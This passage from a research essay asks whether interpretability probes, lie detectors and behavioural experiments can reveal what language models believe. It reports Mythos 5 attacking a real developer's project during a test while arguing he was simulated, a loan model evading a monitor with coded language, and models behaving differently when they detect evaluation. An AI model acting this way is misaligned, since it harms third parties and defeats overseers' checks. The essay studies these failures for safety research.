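Models can also check one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a model's answers by how well they help predict other models' answers. A model trained on 50,000 deceptive answers regained most of its lost accuracy after it was retrained using these scores, without any correct answers. This is encouraging, but models that all simulated the same evaluator would also agree.

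*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides more direct evidence about belief. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, followed each time by a truthful statement of whether the answer was right. They then gave the model tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked about secret objectives, the original model denied having one. The retrained model admitted it so reliably that its answers scored 0.98 out of 1 for identifying the cases with a secret objective, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

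Li and colleagues then tested whether this effect depended on training the model to say what was true or what it believed. They chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to admit that this answer was false mostly eliminated the effect on secret objectives. Training it to insist that the answer was true restored much of the effect. This suggests that honesty generalises better when the labels match the model's beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

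The secret objectives were in the model's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would report goals it had acquired in training. The labels are also hard to obtain for other questions. Li and colleagues had to infer the model's beliefs from its repeated answers before they could train it to report them. That is reasonable for quiz questions, which the model had no evident reason to get wrong. The method would not work for the question about the diamond, because an evaluation simulator would give the same wrong answer every time.

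## Does access to a network's internals identify its beliefs?

When a model's answers don't show what it believes, an observer may be able to look at how the model produces them. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator can give the same answer to every training question but compute it differently, so their activations may differ. The observer must still decide which activations represent the belief, because they aren't labeled. A small language model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations computes about 131,000 activations for each word it reads.

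A hypothesis about a network's beliefs has to include a mapping τ from activations to beliefs. For example, τ might count the network as believing a statement whenever a certain weighted sum of its activations is above zero. The weights don't determine τ. If τ could be any function, an observer could interpret the network as believing or disbelieving any statement, so any conclusion about its beliefs depends on how the observer restricts τ.

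### Searching for truth without labels

Most researchers require τ to be a probe, usually a linear one, trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would also work on questions people can't answer, so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* they replaced the labels with a requirement that beliefs be coherent.

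Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), writes each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From the activations for each version it subtracts the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. The probe then gives the "yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" version a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

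(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from minimising the first by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrong answers to other questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggested that the probe had found something closer to belief than the model's answers. But the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored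 each probe both ways and kept the better result.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss leaves far more than this undetermined. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it does not. This is because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments, and the correct answers have the same loss as all the others.

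The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every property, or that training would find the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by adding either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applying CCS to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies. Nearly half the probes then predicted her answers about companies and the others predicted the correct ones, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

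*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS works only when knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS agreed closely with a standard method that finds the most prominent direction and ignores coherence.

Adding more laws of probability would not solve the problem. Representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and fictional characters can help a model predict what people write, and many of those beliefs are coherent too.

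### Probes trained on labels

Labels rule out "banana", but features other than truth can still fit them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. A probe on the last layer was 82.6 per cent accurate on new statements about science, but only 40.8 per cent accurate, worse than guessing, on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 52.6 per cent. The original training data contained few negations, so a probe for "true and contains no negation" would have fitted that data about as well as a probe for "true".

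More varied data can rule out this rival, but Levinstein and Herrmann list others, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "commonly believed". These are harder to rule out because people can label only the statements they can check.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure on negations came from the model, not the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, the standard for success was low, since a probe passed if its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was higher than 0.5.

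Their test of whether probes create the pattern they report is more convincing. Four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on new statements about animals when they read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. This control is necessary because a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit any labelling of 4,097 statements, unless their activations happen to line up in special ways. A good fit to a small training set is therefore no evidence that the pattern comes from the model.

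Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly may not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain only information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. The probabilities that CCS produces aren't credences either. If a probe gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, training will push these towards 0.99 and 0.01, because this cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001 however confident the network is.

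### Lie detectors in 2026

A probe for belief should reveal when a model says something it doesn't believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested this on two kinds of lie. In the first, the researchers prompted the model to lie about facts it had stated correctly under a neutral prompt. In the second, they trained models to hide something. For example, one model used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

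The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
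| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. Such tests require models whose beliefs researchers already know, and few such models exist.

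The standard probe scored poorly partly because its threshold was set on ordinary text and did not carry over to the trained lies. It still tended to rank those lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in an earlier study of this kind of probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. In tests on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on prompted lies from more capable models. The researchers concluded that current detectors could still help an audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

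Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Models that read activations

Unlike a probe, which answers one question, a language model can learn to answer many questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this on about a million examples. The oracle receives a prompt such as "Is this statement true?" with some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions. The oracle is a working version of the reporter in the diamond example and has a similar ambiguity. If it can reconstruct the original text from the activations, which researchers call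 *text inversion*, it can answer as any reader of the text would, without reporting anything the other model computed.

To test whether oracles can do more than recover the text a model has read, Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts that did not appear in it. They trained models on biographies of invented people, gave them only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without the special training, the figure for the open models was about 5 per cent. On another task, an oracle had to find a secret word that a model hinted at but had learned never to say. It succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles gave no sign of uncertainty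 when they guessed wrongly.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions to discourage text inversion. They recorded activations from the first part of a model's written reasoning and asked about the rest, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

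Sampling ten answers and accepting one only when at least eight agreed also reduced wrong guesses. On the secret-word task, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 46.6 per cent of all answers, but the rule accepted an answer for only 19.4 per cent of the items. Repeated sampling removes random errors, but it would not expose an oracle that consistently reported what a person would infer from the text, because its answers would agree.

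### Changing an activation

Researchers change an activation and watch the output to test whether a network uses the information that a probe or an oracle finds in it.

Suppose a network answers "yes" if exactly one of two lamps is on. Two of its neurons have these activations, which later layers turn into the answer:

| Left lamp | Right lamp | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
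| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | No |
| On | Off | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Off | On | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| On | On | 3 | 3 | No |

If we treat any activation of 2 or more as "on", the first neuron represents the right lamp and the second represents the left one. But we could set the first neuron's cut-off at 1, so that it represents "at least one lamp is on", and the second's at 3, so that it represents "both lamps are on". We could also swap those two cut-offs. In all three cases, what the neurons represent determines the answer in every row.

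An experiment can distinguish these readings. The experimenter turns on only the left lamp, which sets the first neuron to 1, then overwrites the neuron with 2, its value when only the right lamp is on. If the neuron represents the right lamp, the network should answer "no", as though both lamps were on. On either of the other readings, it should still answer "yes".

*Causal abstraction* generalises this test. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these changes for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

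### How many explanations fit a small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, the function from the lamp example. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be running. This produced 159 mappings with an interchange intervention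 accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. Perfect scores on the causal test therefore didn't show which algorithm the network was using.

As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. A larger network has more spare neurons and more possible combinations of them. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one mapping.

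By contrast, when a network was trained to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, then showed no clear change up to six. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network that computes more functions should have fewer spare neurons. This gives some hope that language models, which perform many tasks, will also have fewer possible explanations.

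The counts partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues defined a rival explanation. They counted the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but someone who only wants to know what the network represents could accept both. A network may also perform a calculation twice, in which case both circuits are real. But the search also missed some explanations, because it left out large circuits in the later experiments and never spread one gate over several neurons.

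Nobody can search a large network this way. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But these explanations had to account for only a pair of binary inputs or two kinds of digit. The results do not establish how many would remain valid across the far more varied inputs of a language model.

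### Neuron groups in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, selecting 12 neurons at a time and testing all 4,096 subsets of them.

Some of the questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The first step gives Simba, and the second gives Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with the values they had when the model was answering the first step, "Who is the main character?" This made the model prefer the first-step answer on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

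The full group was seldom needed to change the answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough for Qwen, eight for Llama and seven for Gemma. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it on 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

These sets need not be rival explanations. Their effects were roughly additive, and additive effects can produce separate sets that each reverse the model's preference. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for the right answer by 1 unit. If the preference starts at 4.5, any five neurons will reverse it, and 12 neurons contain two separate sets of five. If it starts at 6.5, seven are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Yavuz found this pattern, with separate sets in 13 of 15 cases where the model's preference was weak and 4 of 13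 where it was strong, although he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the first 12 neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. Although the model used them to answer, Yavuz found no evidence that they contained information about Paris or any other city. Showing that a network uses an activation therefore does not show what the activation represents.

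### When the mapping can be anything

Causal tests are also uninformative if the researcher can choose any mapping, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild conditions an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. In one experiment, such mappings matched randomly initialised networks to an algorithm for a language task with 100 per cent accuracy, even though the networks could not do the task.

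Suppose a network classifies statements as true or false, and someone proposes that it first computes whether Alice would accept a statement and then whether she is right. We can define "Alice is right" to mean that her view matches the network's output. Suppose Alice accepts a statement and the network outputs "true". If we change "Alice accepts it" to "Alice rejects it" and keep "Alice is right" fixed, the network should output "false".

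An unrestricted mapping can make this change by replacing the network's whole internal state with its state for some other statement, one that Alice rejects and the network labels false. The network then outputs "false", as predicted. The theory passes every test of this kind as long as the network's internal state differs from one statement to the next, even if the network has never represented Alice's views.

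A linear mapping has much less freedom because it must represent Alice's view as a single direction in the space of activations, and the researcher may change the state only along that direction. If the network doesn't use Alice's view, its answer usually won't change as the theory predicts.

### What identical predictions reveal

There is also a positive reason to consider linear mappings. Language models usually compute the probability of the next word from a vector f(x), which summarises the text x, and a fixed vector g(y) for each word y:

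P(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all words y′. The log odds of a word y against some reference word y₀ are then f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)]. Suppose a second network has vectors f̃ and g̃ of the same length and gives the same probabilities for every text. Its log odds must also be the same. If the differences between word vectors point in enough directions to span the whole space in both networks, we can solve these equations and obtain

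f(x) = A f̃(x)

with the same invertible matrix A for every text. This is the main result of *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021).

For example, suppose f has two entries, and two of the word differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the second. A text with f = (1, 2) has log odds of 1 and 2 for those words, and the second network gives the same log odds only if f̃ = (1.5, −0.5). For every text, the first entry of f is the sum of the entries of f̃, and the second is their difference.

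The greenhouse models had the same freedom to change coordinates. Any linear probe on one network has an exact counterpart on the other, so if some linear probe of f separates true statements from false ones in one network, another does so in the other. But the most prominent feature can differ between the two. If we multiply the first entry of every f(x) by 10 and divide the first entry of every g(y) by 10, no probability changes, but the first entry of f(x) now varies ten times as much. A method that picks the most prominent direction could therefore find truth in one network and Alice's opinion in another that behaves identically.

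The theorem covers only the final vector, and separately trained networks never match exactly. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) provide evidence that linear comparisons are still informative in practice. They hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks implementing each. They scored the similarity of two networks by how well a linear transformation turns one's activations into the other's. The score was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sorted the list, and was 0.01 between those and the two that counted. On a grammatical task, the score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

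### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their results. If an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and lets us change its behaviour, it may not matter that other explanations work equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but always make the same predictions.

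This reply works for many purposes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a lie detector could help auditors even if it responded to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies specifically. They contrast this with using a detector to show, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The second use needs the right mapping, because it relies on the detector in situations where nobody can check the answer. Two probes that agree in every tested case may disagree in those situations, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which always agree.

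### Restrictions that do the work

Requiring beliefs to be coherent rules out very few mappings from a network's internal states to beliefs. Requiring the mapping to be linear rules out many more, because it stops the mapping from acting as a lookup table, provided the observer tests it on statements that were not used to fit it. But this requirement could also rule out the correct mapping. A network might represent truth along one direction in affirmative sentences and along the opposite direction in negated ones. A linear probe trained on both would then fail even though the network represented the truth of both.

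Truth and Alice's opinion may both be represented linearly, so the observer also needs data on which they differ. Negated sentences distinguish "true" from "true and contains no negation", and giving Alice random opinions distinguishes the content of a review from what she thinks of it. The mapping must stay fixed across tests, because a probe refitted for each test could measure a different feature each time. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly requires one measurement to work for reworded sentences and for logical combinations of them. Each test can rule out only the alternative features that someone has thought of.

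Interventions can then rule out features that the network doesn't use, if the observer chooses the direction beforehand and includes controls like Yavuz's replacement values from other questions. They wouldn't rule out a feature like "people would call this true", which a network might well use to choose its answers.

In the vault example, the AI could have one feature for "the diamond is safe" and another for "the owner will think the diamond is safe". Both features could be linear, work for any wording and affect what the AI does. A probe trained on thefts staged by a trusted operator could tell them apart. But the owner would have to assume that the network represents the diamond's safety in the same way during a trick that no person could stage or understand before relying on the probe to detect one.

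## How far do experiments on language models separate belief from role play, goals and habit?

A language model that does something harmful during a test may think that nobody can get hurt, or it may not care. Suppose it can finish a task only by an action that would hurt someone if the situation were real. Finishing is worth 1 to the model, p is its probability that the situation is a test, and h is its concern about real harm, on the same scale. It acts when

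1 > (1 − p)h

A model with p = 0.9 and h = 5 expects a loss of 0.5, so it acts. A model with p = 0.1 and h = 0.8 thinks the situation is very likely real, but it also acts because it expects a loss of only 0.72. The decision to act therefore confounds belief with utility, as a bet does. An obvious remedy is to change what the model believes.

Suppose an experimenter tells both models that the situation is real. If they believe the message, p falls to 0. The first model then expects a loss of 5 and stops, while the second expects a loss of 0.8 and carries on. If they don't believe it, both carry on. A model that carries on may therefore care fairly little about harm, or it may not have believed the message. It may also have believed the message slightly, since the first model would still carry on if p fell only to 0.81. A model that acted out of habit, without estimating p, would carry on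 too.

The experimenter learns more if the model stops, provided the message changed only the model's belief. A message such as "This is real, so leave it alone" might also stop the second model, because it includes an order that the model could have a separate reason to obey.

The experimenter could also ask the model what it believes. If it answers that the situation is certainly real and acts anyway, h must be below 1. But this inference assumes that the answer reflects the same belief that guides the action.

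### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to compromise a real developer's software project while describing the developer as a simulated character. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. In its first account of the incident, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

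Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with simulated tools and no internet connection. A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work, and the researchers edited this summary just before a key step. They removed wording that described real people as simulated and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer had no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the developer.

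After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. If its answers matched the belief that guided its actions, we could conclude that it cared less about the harm than about finishing the task.

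However, the models' answers depended on what they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, including Mythos 5. It isn't obvious which answer, if either, gives the p in the formula.

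Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to recognise harm when someone asks a direct question, but not to consider harm in the middle of a long and difficult task. The model's conduct would then be closer to habit than to a choice based on p and h. Some of the written reasoning fits this explanation, since only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

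Another possibility is motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches conclusions because they would let it finish the task. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the developer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12 per cent it treated the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was correct. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated.

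The longer Mythos 5 continued its attack, the more often it said, when asked, that the developer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in these 25 runs and judged that the evidence was against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. If the model's goal of finishing the task raises p, we can't treat p and h as separate quantities and solve for one of them. Anthropic found a similar pattern in another incident, where Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

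The model may also have disbelieved the clarifications for a good reason, since the replay really was a simulation. A model that assumed nobody could get hurt would have been right. Mythos 5 considered whether its tools were simulated in only 9 per cent of runs, which counts against this explanation. It does not rule it out, because a model's behaviour can be affected by things it does not write down.

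The researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack. Sixteen earlier clarifications had no effect, but with this section Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The clarifications had already put the developer out of scope, which suggests that the instruction itself made much of the difference. But the new section also repeated that the developer was real, so the experiment does not fully separate obedience from belief.

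### Recognising a test

Järviniemi and colleagues next put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. However, newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the drop.

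The formula leaves out this kind of awareness. To predict how a belief about being tested will affect a model's behaviour, we need to know what the model thinks the test is for. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody can get hurt, but more reason if it thinks researchers are watching for misconduct, even if it also thinks nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32 per cent.

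Two models can also refrain from the same action for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attempted delivery, but GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited scope or harm. If we accept these stated reasons, removing the obstacles would be more likely to change GPT-5.5's behavior than Opus 5.5's.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests may fail to identify a model if its behaviour depends on signs of testing. He calls a model *evaluation-aware* if it responds to a signal that carries information about the test, such as a characteristic style of prompt. For any model that always behaves well, we can define a second model that behaves the same way when the signal is present and differently when it is absent. If every test contains the signal, both models produce the same distribution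 of results. Good results therefore identify only a class of models that behave well under test conditions, including some that behave badly elsewhere.

The result assumes that the evaluator runs a finite set of tests, sees only behaviour, and cannot rule out models that switch in this way. The rival machines in Moore's theorem may need many extra states to count the tests. A model that responds to a signal needs only one switch, so it is harder to dismiss as too complicated.

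If the signal were only correlated with testing, the two models would not be exactly equivalent. Suppose 2 per cent of tests lack the signal, and the second model misbehaves in all of those tests. The chance that it passes 200 independent tests is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02. Evaluators can therefore learn more by making some tests indistinguishable from ordinary use.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used simple fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, behave differently when its prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when the signal was explicit, but not when a prompt conveyed the same purpose indirectly. Ordinary training can therefore produce this kind of switch, but the experiment does not show how often it does so by accident. The model may have learned only to respond to certain wording, so the result does not show that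 it believed anything about being tested. Santos-Grueiro notes that a fragile response to wording and a strategic choice can look the same within the tests. The theorem applies to both. Tests can still expose failures and measure how a model behaves in the conditions they cover.

### Reflex or strategy?

The difference matters for detecting deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, so they can't test whether a detector works. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. We usually have a reasonable idea of what an animal wants, such as food or safety, but we may be unsure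 of both a language model's beliefs and its goals.

Smith and colleagues compare models with a dog that whines at the door as though it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that its owner will misread the whining, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which signalled their nationality without triggering the penalty. The model may have planned to deceive the monitor, or it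 may have acquired a reflex to write critically about some nationalities. They think the reflex is more likely because the training task was narrow.

They suggest placing the model in similar situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and seeing whether its actions change accordingly. For example, an experimenter could tell the loan model that nobody will monitor its summaries. A strategist that believed this would no longer need coded language, whereas a model using it by reflex would continue. But a strategist that disbelieved the message would also continue, so this test has the same weakness as telling Mythos 5 that the developer was real. Varying many cues at once, including some that the model has no reason to doubt, would make disbelief a less plausible explanation.

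Researchers can also study models in more realistic tasks, where their actions may contradict their words. For example, a coding agent might delete a file and then say that it left the file alone. If a model only talks, the observer can only compare its conflicting statements, with no obvious way to choose between them. But realistic tasks also allow more explanations for any given action. Labels based on visible reasoning are becoming a weaker alternative, because models can do more without writing it down and, as Järviniemi and colleagues warn, what they do write may present harmful actions as benign.

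### Role play or intent?

Many experiments get models to deceive by assigning them a role. In an example that Smith and colleagues take from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents. The president asks whether there has been a breach, and the instructions make clear that there has. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this answer as dishonest. It is doubtful that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since a reader of the story would know that the agent was lying.

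To look for further evidence that models treat such prompts as fiction, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the MASK prompts looked like ones they would meet in ordinary use. Most found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real developers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. When the researchers told a model in one of these scenarios that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its usual identity. These questions may have led the model to notice that the scenario was artificial, so its responses do not show what it believed while playing the part.

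One proposed workaround is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes are false. Researchers can produce these more easily than strategic deception, and a detector for them could be useful whatever the model's motive. But researchers still have to decide whether a line in a story is a false statement, and whether the model believes the story while telling it. A model playing an honest character might also say things that are true only in the story.

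In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tried to measure how much behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play 36 characters in a simple grid world. Each character combined one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, with one of nine "belief systems". They then trained other networks to identify these labels from more than a million steps of behaviour. The networks identified motivations with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, but their best result for belief systems was 34.0 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for random guessing.

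These "belief systems" are moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". They describe what a character values and how it regards rules, not what it thinks is true. A character's alignment does not determine whether it believes a bridge is safe, for example. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of goal, and its 34 per cent figure does not measure how well behaviour reveals beliefs about the world.

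Even if the alignments are treated as labels for values, they describe the role the researchers assigned, which may differ from what produced the behaviour. In one example, a prison warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reported the abuse to higher authorities, and this choice scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with its profile. Starace and Soule suggest that the language model's safety training often influenced choices like this one.

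A better classifier might also exceed 34 per cent, so that figure is not a limit on identification. An earlier type of network never exceeded 24 per cent, and a different type reached 34.0 per cent. If a particular classifier fails to tell two characters apart, that does not establish that they are observationally equivalent. The figure shows how much information these methods missed, though the classifiers performed worse when a different language model played the characters.

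### Has the prompt changed the belief?

To catch a model in a lie, researchers often ask it a question in a neutral context, then check whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. This works only if the model's belief stays the same. When Smith and colleagues tested a prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini gave its identity as Qwen. A researcher who assumed Gemini's belief about its identity had not changed would label this a lie.

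But it was very hard to get Gemini to stop saying it was Qwen. Ordinary questions did not work, though strong evidence that it could not be Qwen and unusually forceful prompts sometimes did. Gemini gave up an assigned identity more readily when the researchers had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to pretend to be a much less plausible character. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

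They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, and argued that it should then have been equally persistent when told to pretend. This is reasonable evidence, but an instruction to pretend may also imply that the model can stop. "You are Qwen" does not imply this, so a very obedient model might maintain the Qwen identity for longer without believing it. An experimenter could try to separate belief from obedience by giving the model tasks that depend on its identity without asking about it, such as choosing which company's technical manual to consult.

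### Implanting a known belief

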